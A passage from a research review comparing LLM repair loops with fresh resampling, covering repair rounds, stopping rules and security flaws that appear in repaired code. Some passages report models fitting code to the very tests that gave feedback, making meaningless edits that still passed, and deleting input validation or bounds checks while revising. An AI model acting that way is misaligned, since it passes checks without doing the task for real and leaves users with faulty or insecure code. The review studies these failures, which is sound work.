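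The count of well-formed but wrong statements fell only from 16 to 10 with feedback, which hides a lot of turnover. Fourteen of the original 16 became correct, and eight new ones appeared. Three of the eight had been fully correct after the single attempt. (The two that never changed were apparently the benchmark's fault, because the reference translations were wrong.)

Lean's messages are unlikely to explain the 14 corrections, because Lean accepts such statements and so gives the loop no error to return. More likely, the loop's run began with a different first draft that happened to be right, and some of the model judge's verdicts may have been inconsistent. Resampling had similar turnover. It fixed 11 of the 16 wrong statements but finished with 11 wrong ones, so it must have introduced at least six new ones. With either method, 7–8% of the statements that Lean accepted still had the wrong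 meaning, according to the judge.

No person checked the statements' meanings, and the size of the improvement depends on the judge. On a symbolic measure that compares the structure of two formulas, 44.1% of statements were right both before and after feedback, and 43.5% were right after resampling. Dai and colleagues argue that this measure penalises harmless rewording that the model adopts to satisfy Lean, and their examples support this. Either way, feedback and resampling perform about equally.

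*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) reports a smaller test, from a search for numerical methods, that also found little difference. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 proposals refined after a failure (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%).

### Self-repair under equal budgets

Error feedback sometimes helps more than fresh attempts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model explain each test failure and then rewrite the program. They compared the results with those from the same number of fresh drafts, counting every draft and repair as one program.

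Whether repair beat fresh attempts depended on how GPT-4 divided its attempts between drafts and repairs. On 300 programming challenges from the APPS collection, when GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh drafts. When it wrote two drafts and repaired each ten times, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh drafts. The best setting improved GPT-4's pass rate by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing overall on the same challenges, though it gained up to 34% on the hardest ones.

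Better explanations of the errors helped much more. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. Repairs based on GPT-4's own explanations passed the tests 33.3% of the time, compared with 52.6% for repairs based on the human explanations. On competition-level problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human explanations. Repair was therefore limited partly by GPT-4's ability to diagnose the error from a terse test failure.

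Having a stronger model write the explanations also helped. With those explanations, repairs by Code Llama and GPT-3.5 beat fresh drafts at every budget, although the main comparison measured budgets only by the number of programs and left out the price of the stronger model. A developer who can pay for the stronger model might do better to have it write the program.

### Detailed and bare messages

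*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer and any available worked solution to write advice for the model solving the problem. The experimenters masked the final answer in the advice, and the solver had up to ten attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Scout finished 33.3 points higher with this advice than with the bare message "The answer is wrong!" On GPQA, the gain for three Llama models was between 6.6 and 13.1 points.

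The solvers still did not use all the advice they were given. On AIME, even the best finished 15–25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all of it. For two versions of Claude 3.7, a model classified 63–100% of the remaining errors, depending on the task, as failures to follow clear and correct advice. Jiang and colleagues could not explain these failures, which did not track the solver's confidence or its familiarity with the subject. Discarding answers the solver had already given helped, so repetition is probably part of the problem.

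The study did not test independent fresh attempts, and the Llama solvers ran at temperature 0, where fresh attempts would mostly have been identical. Its large gains therefore can't be compared with those from resampling. The advice also came from a model that had the answer, whereas most validators can only check outputs against rules.

Ordinary compiler messages give a more realistic test. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) planted a single type error in each of 60 programs and asked an agent using a 14-billion-parameter open model to repair them. The agent received one of four kinds of report: test failures alone, the two conflicting types, the conflict with its location, or the whole chain of inferences behind the conflict. More detail improved the repair rate, and type-error reports helped more than test failures alone. The usual short message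 pointed to the wrong line in 21 of the 60 programs, once by 44 lines, so the long version was more likely to include the real mistake.

When the agent fixed the type error, the program passed every test 97.9% of the time. This figure is partly due to how the experimenters designed the task. In an earlier version, the tests never reached some of the planted errors, so the agent could make meaningless edits there and still pass the tests. Krishnamurthi and Flatt then strengthened the tests until every planted error caused at least five failures. Many real validators have no second check like these tests.

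The model also has to be able to act on the details in an error message. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), which gave models access to a compiler, found the clearest benefit for errors whose messages pointed directly to an edit, such as a syntax error with its line number. Messages about missing code could be more ambiguous.

### The cost of showing the failed attempt

Even if detailed error messages help, repair often does no better than resampling. This is probably because the repair prompt also contains the failed output, which can make the next attempt worse.

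Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested the parts of the prompt separately. They gave two models difficult theorems to prove in Lean and held one failed proof for each theorem constant. They then sampled four new proofs under each of several prompts. Because the theorem is already in formal language, a proof that Lean accepts is correct. The table gives the number of theorems solved at least once.

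| Added to the request for a correct proof | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and an unrelated error message | 26 | 16 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

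(Thirty of the theorems used notation that the current version of Lean's library rejects, so no prompt could have solved them.)

Showing Qwen the failed proof sharply reduced the number of theorems it solved. Adding the matching error message brought the number back to 40, but this was only about the level of a fresh attempt. An unrelated message recovered much less, so the content of the matching message helped. Most of the recovery came from 50 theorems where the failed proof used syntax from an obsolete version of Lean. On those, the matching message raised the number solved from 8 to 25, compared with a rise from 10 to 15 on the other 117. DeepSeek-Prover showed no recovery.

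When the prompt included its own failed proof, Qwen reproduced that proof exactly in 16.6% of samples, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. A failed proof of another theorem caused almost no such copying and did not detectably lower the success rate, so the extra length of the prompt was probably not the problem. When the prompt left out the failed proof, a correct error message did no better than an unrelated one.

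Repair still did worse than fresh attempts when given more rounds. On 11 problems for each model, with 64 attempts, Qwen solved 44.5% with failed proofs and error messages and 62.8% with fresh attempts, though this gap is uncertain with so few problems. DeepSeek-Prover solved 24.5% and 75.3%, respectively. Comparing the methods at an equal number of calls also favors repair, because its prompts were 66 to 80 times as long. The gaps were wider at an equal total number of tokens.

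Verma found the same pattern in code. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters repeated the failed program nearly unchanged in 33–68% of retries when the prompt contained it, and in 2–14% when it did not. Showing the models real test output did not measurably help more than just telling them that the program had failed. Seeing the failed program hurt better models less. The loss was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed attempt is a better starting point.

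*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found that the content of the feedback did help on harder cases. It tested 290 combinations of task and small model in which eight earlier samples had all failed. Showing the model only the failed program led to 8 solutions. Adding facts from real test runs raised this to 26, while adding generic text in the same format raised it to only 11. Resampling also produced 26 solutions.

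A developer can therefore keep the advice and drop the failed output, though the evidence for this is mixed. Li and Li found that doing so avoided most of the loss but did no better than a fresh attempt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports a larger benefit for programs that control robots. Given concise feedback suited to the task, the model recovered from 89.7% of failures when it wrote a new program, compared with 21.4% when it edited the old one. The instruction and the visible code both differed between the two conditions, so the cause is unclear. In the study's main evaluation, feedback about the actual failure did no better than feedback about a different kind of failure (a difference of −0.8 points), which suggests that the benefit came from general advice about the task.

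### What could reconcile the results

Let *p* again be the chance that a fresh attempt is right, and let *q* be the chance that one repair of a failed draft succeeds. For a single extra call, repair is better when *q* is greater than *p*. Olausson and colleagues found that *p* and *q* both tend to be higher on easier tasks, which makes it hard to predict which method will do better.

The value of *q* also varies between drafts of the same task. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) took ten wrong proofs of one theorem and ran five repair loops from each. Some of the proofs could usually be repaired within a few rounds. Results varied more between starting proofs than between repeated runs from the same proof.

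As a hypothetical example, suppose that a fresh draft succeeds 20% of the time, and that half of the failed drafts are near misses, which a repair fixes 60% of the time, while the other half are beyond repair. The first repair of a failed draft then succeeds 30% of the time on average, compared with 20% for a fresh draft. With ten calls and a sound validator, five drafts with one repair each solve the task 94.5% of the time, and ten fresh drafts solve it 89.3% of the time. One draft with nine repairs solves it only 60% of the time, because 40% of first drafts are beyond repair.

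This reproduces the pattern in the GPT-4 experiments on APPS, where repair did better than resampling when many drafts got one repair each, but worse when a few drafts got many repairs. *Prover Agent* (2025) shows the same pattern in Lean proofs. Repair did worse than continued sampling when it began after 1 or 10 drafts, but better when it began after 50 or 100, when fresh sampling had almost stopped producing new solutions.

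Repair should also help more than a fresh attempt when the failed attempt contains real progress. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Twenty fresh attempts solved only about 5%. Returning the last proof with Lean's errors gave the largest improvement of any component they tested, ahead of longer memory and library search. In their system, the model can leave a gap in a proof, and Lean reports what remains to be shown there. The next attempt can keep the finished parts, which is much harder with a graph colouring, where changing one colour can create conflicts elsewhere.

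Whether feedback beats resampling also depends on the model. In *DualityCert* (2026), which concerns repairing claims in theoretical physics, two models had the same budget of eleven attempts. Feedback-based strategies scored 10.3 points lower than resampling with DeepSeek-Chat and 14.7 points higher with Qwen-Plus. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified programs, reports steady gains from feedback for Gemini, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B did better with parallel samples on the same computing budget. Requena and colleagues also found that stronger models gained more from their system. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair did at least as well as resampling for three of four models, though at different temperatures.

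Training may account for some of this. *InCoder-32B* (2026) trained a coding model on sequences of a failed attempt, the tool's message and the corrected solution. Such training should make a model less likely to copy its mistakes. Most of the experiments isolating the effect of error messages used small models, and Li and Li switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Current frontier models can probably make better use of error messages than these experiments suggest, but nobody has run an equally careful comparison on one.

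Messages are most valuable when they contain something the model could not have worked out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's comment on a flawed response. In natural conversations, the comment raised the share of resolved problems from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The comparison did not include fresh attempts, but resampling would be unlikely to help as much, because a validator that checks only form cannot identify the sample the user wanted.

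## Experiments on the number of repair rounds and the kinds of error repaired

Developers usually cap a repair loop at three or five rounds and seldom explain why. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) let existing tools run for up to ten rounds to see what the later rounds add.

### What each round adds

Kiecker and colleagues used five set-ups, each with its own task and dataset. OpenCodeInterpreter and INTERVENOR write code, CASCADE and a plain chat loop write tests, and LDB translates programs from one language to another. A variant of OpenCodeInterpreter left the tests out of the first prompt. Every set-up ran with three cheap models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the percentage increase in completed tasks from each round to the next, averaged over the models, so 100% means the number doubled.

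| Set-up | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

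Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, but a limit of three would have suited some tools better than others. OpenCodeInterpreter gained little after the first round. The plain chat loop reached an estimated 79% of its final level after three rounds and 89% after four, though these figures are approximate because they come from compounding averages.

The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows show how much the first prompt can matter. When the first prompt didn't include the tests, the first repair round raised the number of completed tasks nearly tenfold. The dataset was MBPP, whose task descriptions usually omit the name of the function that the tests call, so the error messages probably supplied information that the prompt should have contained. A large gain from repair can therefore result from an incomplete first prompt.

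Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the workflow affects the shape of the curve more than the model does. With LDB, Qwen began near 30% and Gemma near 85%, yet both curves flattened at roughly the same round. Their conclusion is plausible, but each tool had its own dataset, so the tasks may explain some of the difference between tools. The OpenCodeInterpreter pair is the only comparison on the same tasks. The researchers also didn't repeat every run, so some of the small late gains could be noise.

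In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Johin Arimbur ran seven models on HumanEval and MBPP with up to four repair rounds. Repair raised pass rates by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two rounds produced 76–95% of the gain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, rising 17.1 points to 90.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash finished higher, gaining 9.8 points to reach 96.3%. Pro started at only 73.2%, partly because its written reasoning sometimes got mixed up with the code that the experiment extracted. All these figures count programs that passed the same tests that had supplied the feedback, so a program that the loop had merely fitted to the tests would count as repaired.

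Arimbur compared repair with resampling, which drew five fresh samples per HumanEval task. Repair led by 2.4 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 3.6 with Llama 4 Scout, tied with Qwen3 32B, and trailed by 3.1 with Llama 3.1 8B. Repair used 11–54% fewer tokens, but this difference is misleading because the repair loop stopped at the first success, while resampling drew all five samples even when the first one passed. For Llama 3.3 70B, the published counts work out to 236 repair-loop calls of about 475 tokens each and 820 samples of about 280 tokens each. Resampling that stopped at the first success would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

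### Which errors a loop repairs

The kind of error matters at least as much as the number of rounds. On HumanEval, Arimbur found that repair loops fixed about 77% of name errors (using a variable or function that does not exist), 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but returns the wrong result. On MBPP, whose tasks are shorter, they fixed about 63% of failed assertions.

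A name error includes the offending name and a line number, which show what to change and where. A failed assertion shows that the result is wrong, but the mistake may be anywhere in the program or in the model's interpretation of the task. Most schema-check messages are as easy to act on as name errors. For example, a model can respond to "The required field 'severity' is missing" by adding a value, whether or not the source gives a severity.

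Detailed error messages give limited help on hard problems. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) took the 32 LeetCode programming problems that four models had failed most often and allowed ten attempts at each, in Python and Java. After a wrong answer, the model saw the failing input, the expected output and its own output. Only 34% of wrong answers led to a program that passed more tests on the next attempt, though not necessarily all of them, compared with 20% of programs that ran out of time. The loops fixed 15 of 17 compile errors, but wrong answers and timeouts made up about 95% of all failures.

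The same experiment gives reason not to treat three rounds as a universal limit. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved on 56% of their wrong answers, compared with 27% for two models without reasoning. The reasoning models kept solving new problems over many rounds, while the others mostly levelled off after one or two. Zhang and Kothari did not compare these repairs with fresh attempts.

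Repair loops fix the easy errors early, so hard errors make up more of those that remain. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) reports that failed assertions made up 79–100% of the failures left after repair on three benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical coding tasks, adding a trace, which records what the program did as it ran, cut identical resubmissions from 28% to 8%. Repair with one trace fixed 26.7% of the remaining failures on that benchmark, compared with 22.4% for fresh sampling. On LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are more algorithmic, fresh sampling fixed 6.5% and repair with one trace fixed 4.9%.

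### When the missing piece is outside the prompt

A message can also name the fault exactly and still not enable the model to fix it, because the correction depends on information the model has not seen. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, removed error-handling code from 304 Java methods and asked models to restore it. An example is a check that stops a program with an error if someone tries to start the same service twice. The models received the method and the developers' tests for the missing behaviour. A tool called ExCoder could add context from the rest of the project, including the available functions and variables, how to construct each error, and which lines the tests reached.

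The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, with and without four rounds of compiler and test feedback. The last column adds automatically generated tests that the feedback loop did not use.

| Method | Passed developers' tests | Passed generated tests too |
|---|---|---|
| No added context, no repair | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| No added context, four rounds | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| ExCoder context, no repair | 85.9% | 75.7% |
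| ExCoder context, four rounds | 96.0% | 79.0% |

One attempt with the context did slightly better than four rounds of repair without it. Most repairs came in the first round, after which the loop without context stopped improving about 12 points below the loop with it. For example, in one output from ExCoder itself, whose context did not cover everything, the model worked out the right condition but called `getErrorMessage()` on an object whose function was `getMessage()`. The compiler's message may not include the correct name, as with the nonexistent names in Lean's mathematical library. This probably explains why name errors were so easy to repair on HumanEval, where each task is self-contained, and can be much harder to repair in a large project.

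With context, repair added 10.1 points on the developers' tests but only 3.2 when the generated tests also counted, as the last column shows. So most of the extra successes had passed only the tests that the loop used as feedback. The generated tests record how the original code behaved, so some outputs may fail them because of harmless differences. But when two programmers and Claude Opus 5 compared the original code with unrepaired outputs that had passed the developers' tests, about a quarter of the outputs behaved differently, with or without ExCoder's context.

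Most of these were too lenient. In one project, a video post could have either an embed code or a file, but not both. The original code rejected a file whenever an embed code had been set, but the model's version accepted the file if the embed code was an empty string. The developers' only test of this rule used the word "something" as the embed code, so it could not distinguish the two versions.

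### Frontier coding agents

Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested much stronger models on longer work. Its benchmark draws on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent receives 20 requests in a row, each building on its code from the previous one, and hidden tests check every submission. The agent can edit and run its code many times before submitting, so a round here is one rejected submission and may include dozens of model calls.

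When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, one round repaired 45% of the faulty submissions by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, 37% of those by GLM-5.2, and about 30% of those by GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3. They then repeated the message for up to eight rounds with the last two models. The repaired share rose to 54% for GPT-5.6-sol and 59% for Kimi K3, with little gain after round four.

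The next table gives the chance that a round repairs an output that is still failing, calculated from the published figures. Its last row uses the earlier hypothetical case, in which half the failed drafts are near misses and half are beyond repair.

| Case | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models on HumanEval | 34% | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol on BOBA-Bench | 30% | 12% | 10% | 6% |
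| Kimi K3 on BOBA-Bench | 31% | 16% | 10% | 8% |
| Hypothetical mixture | 30% | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The rates fall similarly for older models on short exercises and for 2026 agents on real projects. They also fall in the hypothetical case, where the model is equally good at repair in every round, because the nearly correct outputs are fixed first and a growing share of the rest are beyond repair. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not show that a model gets worse as the conversation grows, although copying its own mistakes may add to the effect.

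Models needed fewer repair rounds when the error message was more informative. When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 repaired 46–47% of faulty submissions in one round, about as many as in three rounds with only a notice that the submission had failed. *ExecCritic* (2026) found a similar benefit from better feedback with a smaller model on SWE-bench Verified. Feedback from model-written tests raised the share of issues resolved from 68.3% to 72.6%, and feedback from the benchmark's own tests raised it to 77.6%.

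More reasoning within each round does not reliably lead to larger gains. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), DeepSeek V4 produced 69,200 tokens of reasoning per feedback round and gained 6 points, while GPT-6 Sol produced 3,200 and gained 20. Across ten settings, the gain had almost no correlation with the amount of reasoning and was more closely related to how much of the program the agent changed.

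Extra repair rounds can also break working code. When Cuadron and Gupta sent the bare message after failed requests throughout a chain, the share of chains that ended in working code rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. But the share in which a previously passing test failed along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

False rejections mostly wasted effort and rarely led models to break correct work. Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random more than 4,000 times, and GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra broke their own correct work in fewer than 2% of cases. When half of all correct submissions were falsely rejected, responding to those rejections took about a third of all model calls, and most of the checker's benefit disappeared.

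### When to stop, restart or ask a person

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit on the number of repair rounds. In *SAFEdit*, Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues (2026) limited GPT-4.1 to three rounds and used a program to turn test logs into short diagnoses. Their loop raised the success rate on code-editing tasks from 51.2% to 68.6%. They did not try a longer loop, so it is unknown how many more tasks extra rounds would have solved. Long loops can also use many calls without success. On BOBA-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol typically needed 16.5 calls for the faults it repaired, but used 78 on each fault it never repaired.

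Coding agents often keep editing after the visible tests pass. Stopping them at that point can reduce the number of issues they resolve when the tests are incomplete. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined a rule that stops an agent once the tests have passed twice. The rule lowered the share of issues resolved by 2.8 points with one agent program and 0.3 with another, because the later edits repaired slightly more patches than they broke. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more patches than they repaired, and the rule raised the share resolved by 0.9 points.

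A stopping rule can instead depend on progress. In *JevCoder* (2026), a separate judge decided whether a newly passing check meant that the work was finished. The system resolved 45 issues when it submitted automatically once the judge decided the work was finished, compared with 39 when the repair model decided when to submit. With a rule that ended stalled attempts, it resolved 27 of 72 tasks, the same number as when those attempts were allowed to continue.

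Another option is to clear the conversation and restart from the original task. To decide when to restart, Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted an exponential curve to the effectiveness of successive repairs, *E*(*t*) = *E*₀e^(−*λt*), where *t* is the number of repair rounds, *E*₀ is the initial effectiveness and *λ* is the rate of decline. Effectiveness has fallen by *θ* percent after ln(100/(100 − *θ*))/*λ* rounds, and they restarted after that number of rounds, rounded up. For Llama 3.1 8B, *λ* was 1.11, so an 80% decline took 1.4 rounds and the restart came after two.

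With six attempts in total, restarting at the 80% point raised the HumanEval scores of all nine models tested. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 81.7%, though some of the other gains were only a single problem. Restarting at the 50% point raised the scores of seven models and slightly lowered those of the other two.

This is decent evidence for restarting, but weaker evidence for the formula. Adnan and Kuhn fitted the curves on the same benchmark they used to test the restarts, and they tried only two thresholds. The models are also old. Their interpretation, that models lose most of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, does not follow from the curve, because the hypothetical mixture declines in a similar way. A restart could help simply because a fresh draft may be nearly correct when the current one is beyond repair.

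A restart has to discard the faulty work to have this effect. When Cuadron and Gupta gave three models a new conversation but left the broken code in place and did not mention the failure, the models did no better on the next request.

None of these experiments tested having a person take over when repair stalls, but they suggest when that would be worthwhile. In Zhang and Kothari's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 made ten attempts at one LeetCode problem. Every program exceeded the time limit, and nine of the ten passed exactly 99.56% of the tests. The high pass rate made the program look almost finished, but it probably needed a different algorithm. A repeated error with no change in the test results is a better reason to involve a person than the number of rounds alone.

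The person can help without taking over the whole task. For another round, it may be enough to name the correct function, point out the failing case or confirm that the source gives no value. Without that information, the loop may end with an invented value, as it did with the incident checklist. In long runs on mathematical statements, faithfulness can also fall even as more outputs pass validation.

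## Experiments on security flaws in repaired code

A program can compile and pass all its tests but still have security flaws. Most compilers and test suites do not check for these, so a repair loop that relies on them gives the model no feedback about security flaws in its first draft. The loop can also introduce flaws, because a model fixing one error may change code that was already safe. For example, the model may remove a check on user input, and the validator will accept the new version if no test supplies malicious input.

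Current agents pass functional tests far more often than security tests. SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects, tests function and security separately. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran four models on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did best on the functional tests, passed them on 82% of tasks and passed the security tests on 21%.

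### Ten rounds of "improvement"

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, measured how repeated rewriting affects safe code. They started with ten security-critical C and Java programs, such as a password store and a database query builder, in which analysers and expert reviewers had found no flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, without human intervention between rounds.

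| The prompt asked for | Distinct flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| More features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. (The paper's headline figure, a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the programs supposedly started with none.) In one case, GPT-4o responded to a request for speed by removing a memory function's bounds checks in the first round. Requests for better security improved the code in 27% of rounds, mostly the first three. Later rounds often added subtler flaws, for example by replacing a standard encryption library with home-made code.

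GPT-4o received no error messages, so this experiment was not a repair loop in the usual sense. The experiment shows the risk of rewriting code without feedback. Some of the increase in flaws may also reflect larger programs, since requests for features call for new code. A 10% rise in complexity was associated with a 14.3% rise in flaws.

The measuring tools are another source of doubt. Shukla and colleagues used manual review and three static analysers. Such analysers recognise known risky patterns, so they can miss a missing permission check or a flaw in the program's logic, and they can raise false alarms. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analysers with human judgements of 1,080 model-written samples. Semgrep matched the human judgements on only 65% of the samples, even though it passed 60% as secure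 and people passed 61%. CodeQL, one of the three tools in the GPT-4o experiment, matched them on 61%, about as often as a tool that called every sample secure. The manual review should have caught some of the analysers' mistakes, but Shukla and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers and the tools agreed.

### Replications

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten rounds on 24 programs in Python and Java. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the runs ended with more Semgrep alerts than they began with. With newer models, critical and high-severity alerts increased in 10.5% of runs for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-4o figure also includes minor alerts, so comparing it with the others doesn't measure how much models have improved.

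Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied a real repair loop. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform files, which describe cloud servers, storage and access rights. One validator checked the syntax and another, Checkov, checked security rules, and the errors went back to the model for up to five rounds. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% in round zero to 83.1% in round three, then barely moved. (Files that passed everything left the loop, so later averages cover the harder cases.)

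In 24.8% of the rounds that Agyekum and Santos could compare, the model broke a security check that had passed before. The true rate may be much lower, because one check can apply to several parts of a file. If a file has two storage buckets and one loses its encryption, the encryption check passes for one bucket and fails for the other. The check can also fail because the model added a new, unencrypted bucket. The rate was 5.2% when counting only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, but that count misses real damage to a single bucket. Checks usually broke because the model reorganised the file while fixing something else. Rounds that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Checkov's results were fed back to the model, so it could receive reports of the damage, and 37% of the broken checks later passed again.

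None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. The closest evidence is *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), which tested agents on projects with secure or insecure existing code. It reports that on C and C++ tasks, every agent wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. The models tested on those tasks included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A flaw that survives one round of repair could therefore make the next round's code less secure too, though the study did not test repair loops.

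### A security analyser as the validator

One remedy is to include a security analyser in the feedback loop. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o reports from Bandit, which checks security, and Pylint, which checks general quality, for up to ten rounds on 470 Python tasks. They kept a revision only if it scored at least as well as the previous version. The share of programs with security alerts fell from about 44% to 13–15%, and the share passing their functional tests rose from about 37% to 47%. About 5% of the proposed revisions added security flaws.

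Bandit both gave the feedback and measured the result, so the fall in alerts may overstate the gain in security. In the paper's worked example, an alert disappears without a usable repair. Bandit flagged a database query that inserted a table name directly into the command text. GPT-4o replaced the table name with a placeholder, which is the standard fix for values that a user supplies. Blyth and colleagues count this as resolved, but SQLite does not allow placeholders for table names, so the new function would print an error and return nothing every time.

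In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used alerts from a static analyser as feedback but judged security separately, with test suites, live attacks or a model judge. They tested three models on three sets of Python tasks. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, whose designers chose tasks that tend to trigger analyser alerts. "Steering" interrupts the model when a line triggers an alert, deletes that line and adds the alert to the prompt.

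| Method | Works | Secure | Works and secure | Works, no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% |
| Model criticises its own code, no analyser | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% |
| Repair loop with Bandit | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% |
| Steering with Semgrep | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% |

The repair loop improved the results by 44 points when measured by alerts, but by 14 points when measured by the judge's verdicts. Self-criticism without an analyser achieved most of the 14-point gain. The judge is imperfect. Its verdicts matched those of each of two human experts on nearly three-quarters of a sample, while the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. With two older Qwen models, no method significantly raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

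The models mostly repaired flaws that had a simple local fix. With Steering, DeepSeek made 30 of 99 programs secure after an alert about an unsafe XML parser and broke two. A safer parser can directly replace the unsafe one. DeepSeek also did well on `eval`, a function that runs text as code, but Qwen2.5-72B fixed 2 such programs and broke 23. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the program. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) found a similar divide without an analyser. Repeated prompting reliably fixed database queries and the handling of special characters, but results for session management, timeouts and web headers remained inconsistent.

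The analysers miss many flaws. On SecEvalPlus, another of the three task sets, 62–87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. A loop that fixed every alert would have left nearly all of them unchanged.

False alarms did more damage. BaxBench, the third set, asks for web servers that accept connections from other machines, a setting that Semgrep flags as risky. Under Steering, the models removed this setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the original server had worked, even though their instructions were to put the task first. The repair loop with Bandit cut the share of DeepSeek's servers that worked from 65.9% to 2.4%. No attack succeeded against the repaired servers, but only because hardly any could be reached. By contrast, in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, frontier agents seldom broke correct work when they were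 falsely told, without details, that it had failed. The experiments used different models, but a false message that names a line to change is probably more dangerous than one that gives no details.

An analyser can also be used only as a gate, rejecting any revision that adds an alert. With GPT-5-Nano, this reduced the share of runs with more serious alerts from 11.5% to zero. But a model reviewer found more hidden security problems than at the start in 20.8% of gated runs, compared with 12.5% of ungated ones. In one case, a model asked to simplify a program deleted the function that validated user input, and neither Semgrep nor CodeQL flagged the change. Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encourages riskier rewriting. This explanation is speculative, since the difference is about eight runs in 96, but the gate clearly did not remove the hidden problems.

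### Feedback from attacks that worked

Le and colleagues tried a validator that attacks the program. One model writes scripts that call the program with hostile inputs, and a sandbox runs them. A second stage checks the record of each run for a violation, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder, and discards scripts that fake one. If an attack succeeds, the coding model receives the input, the record and the reason.

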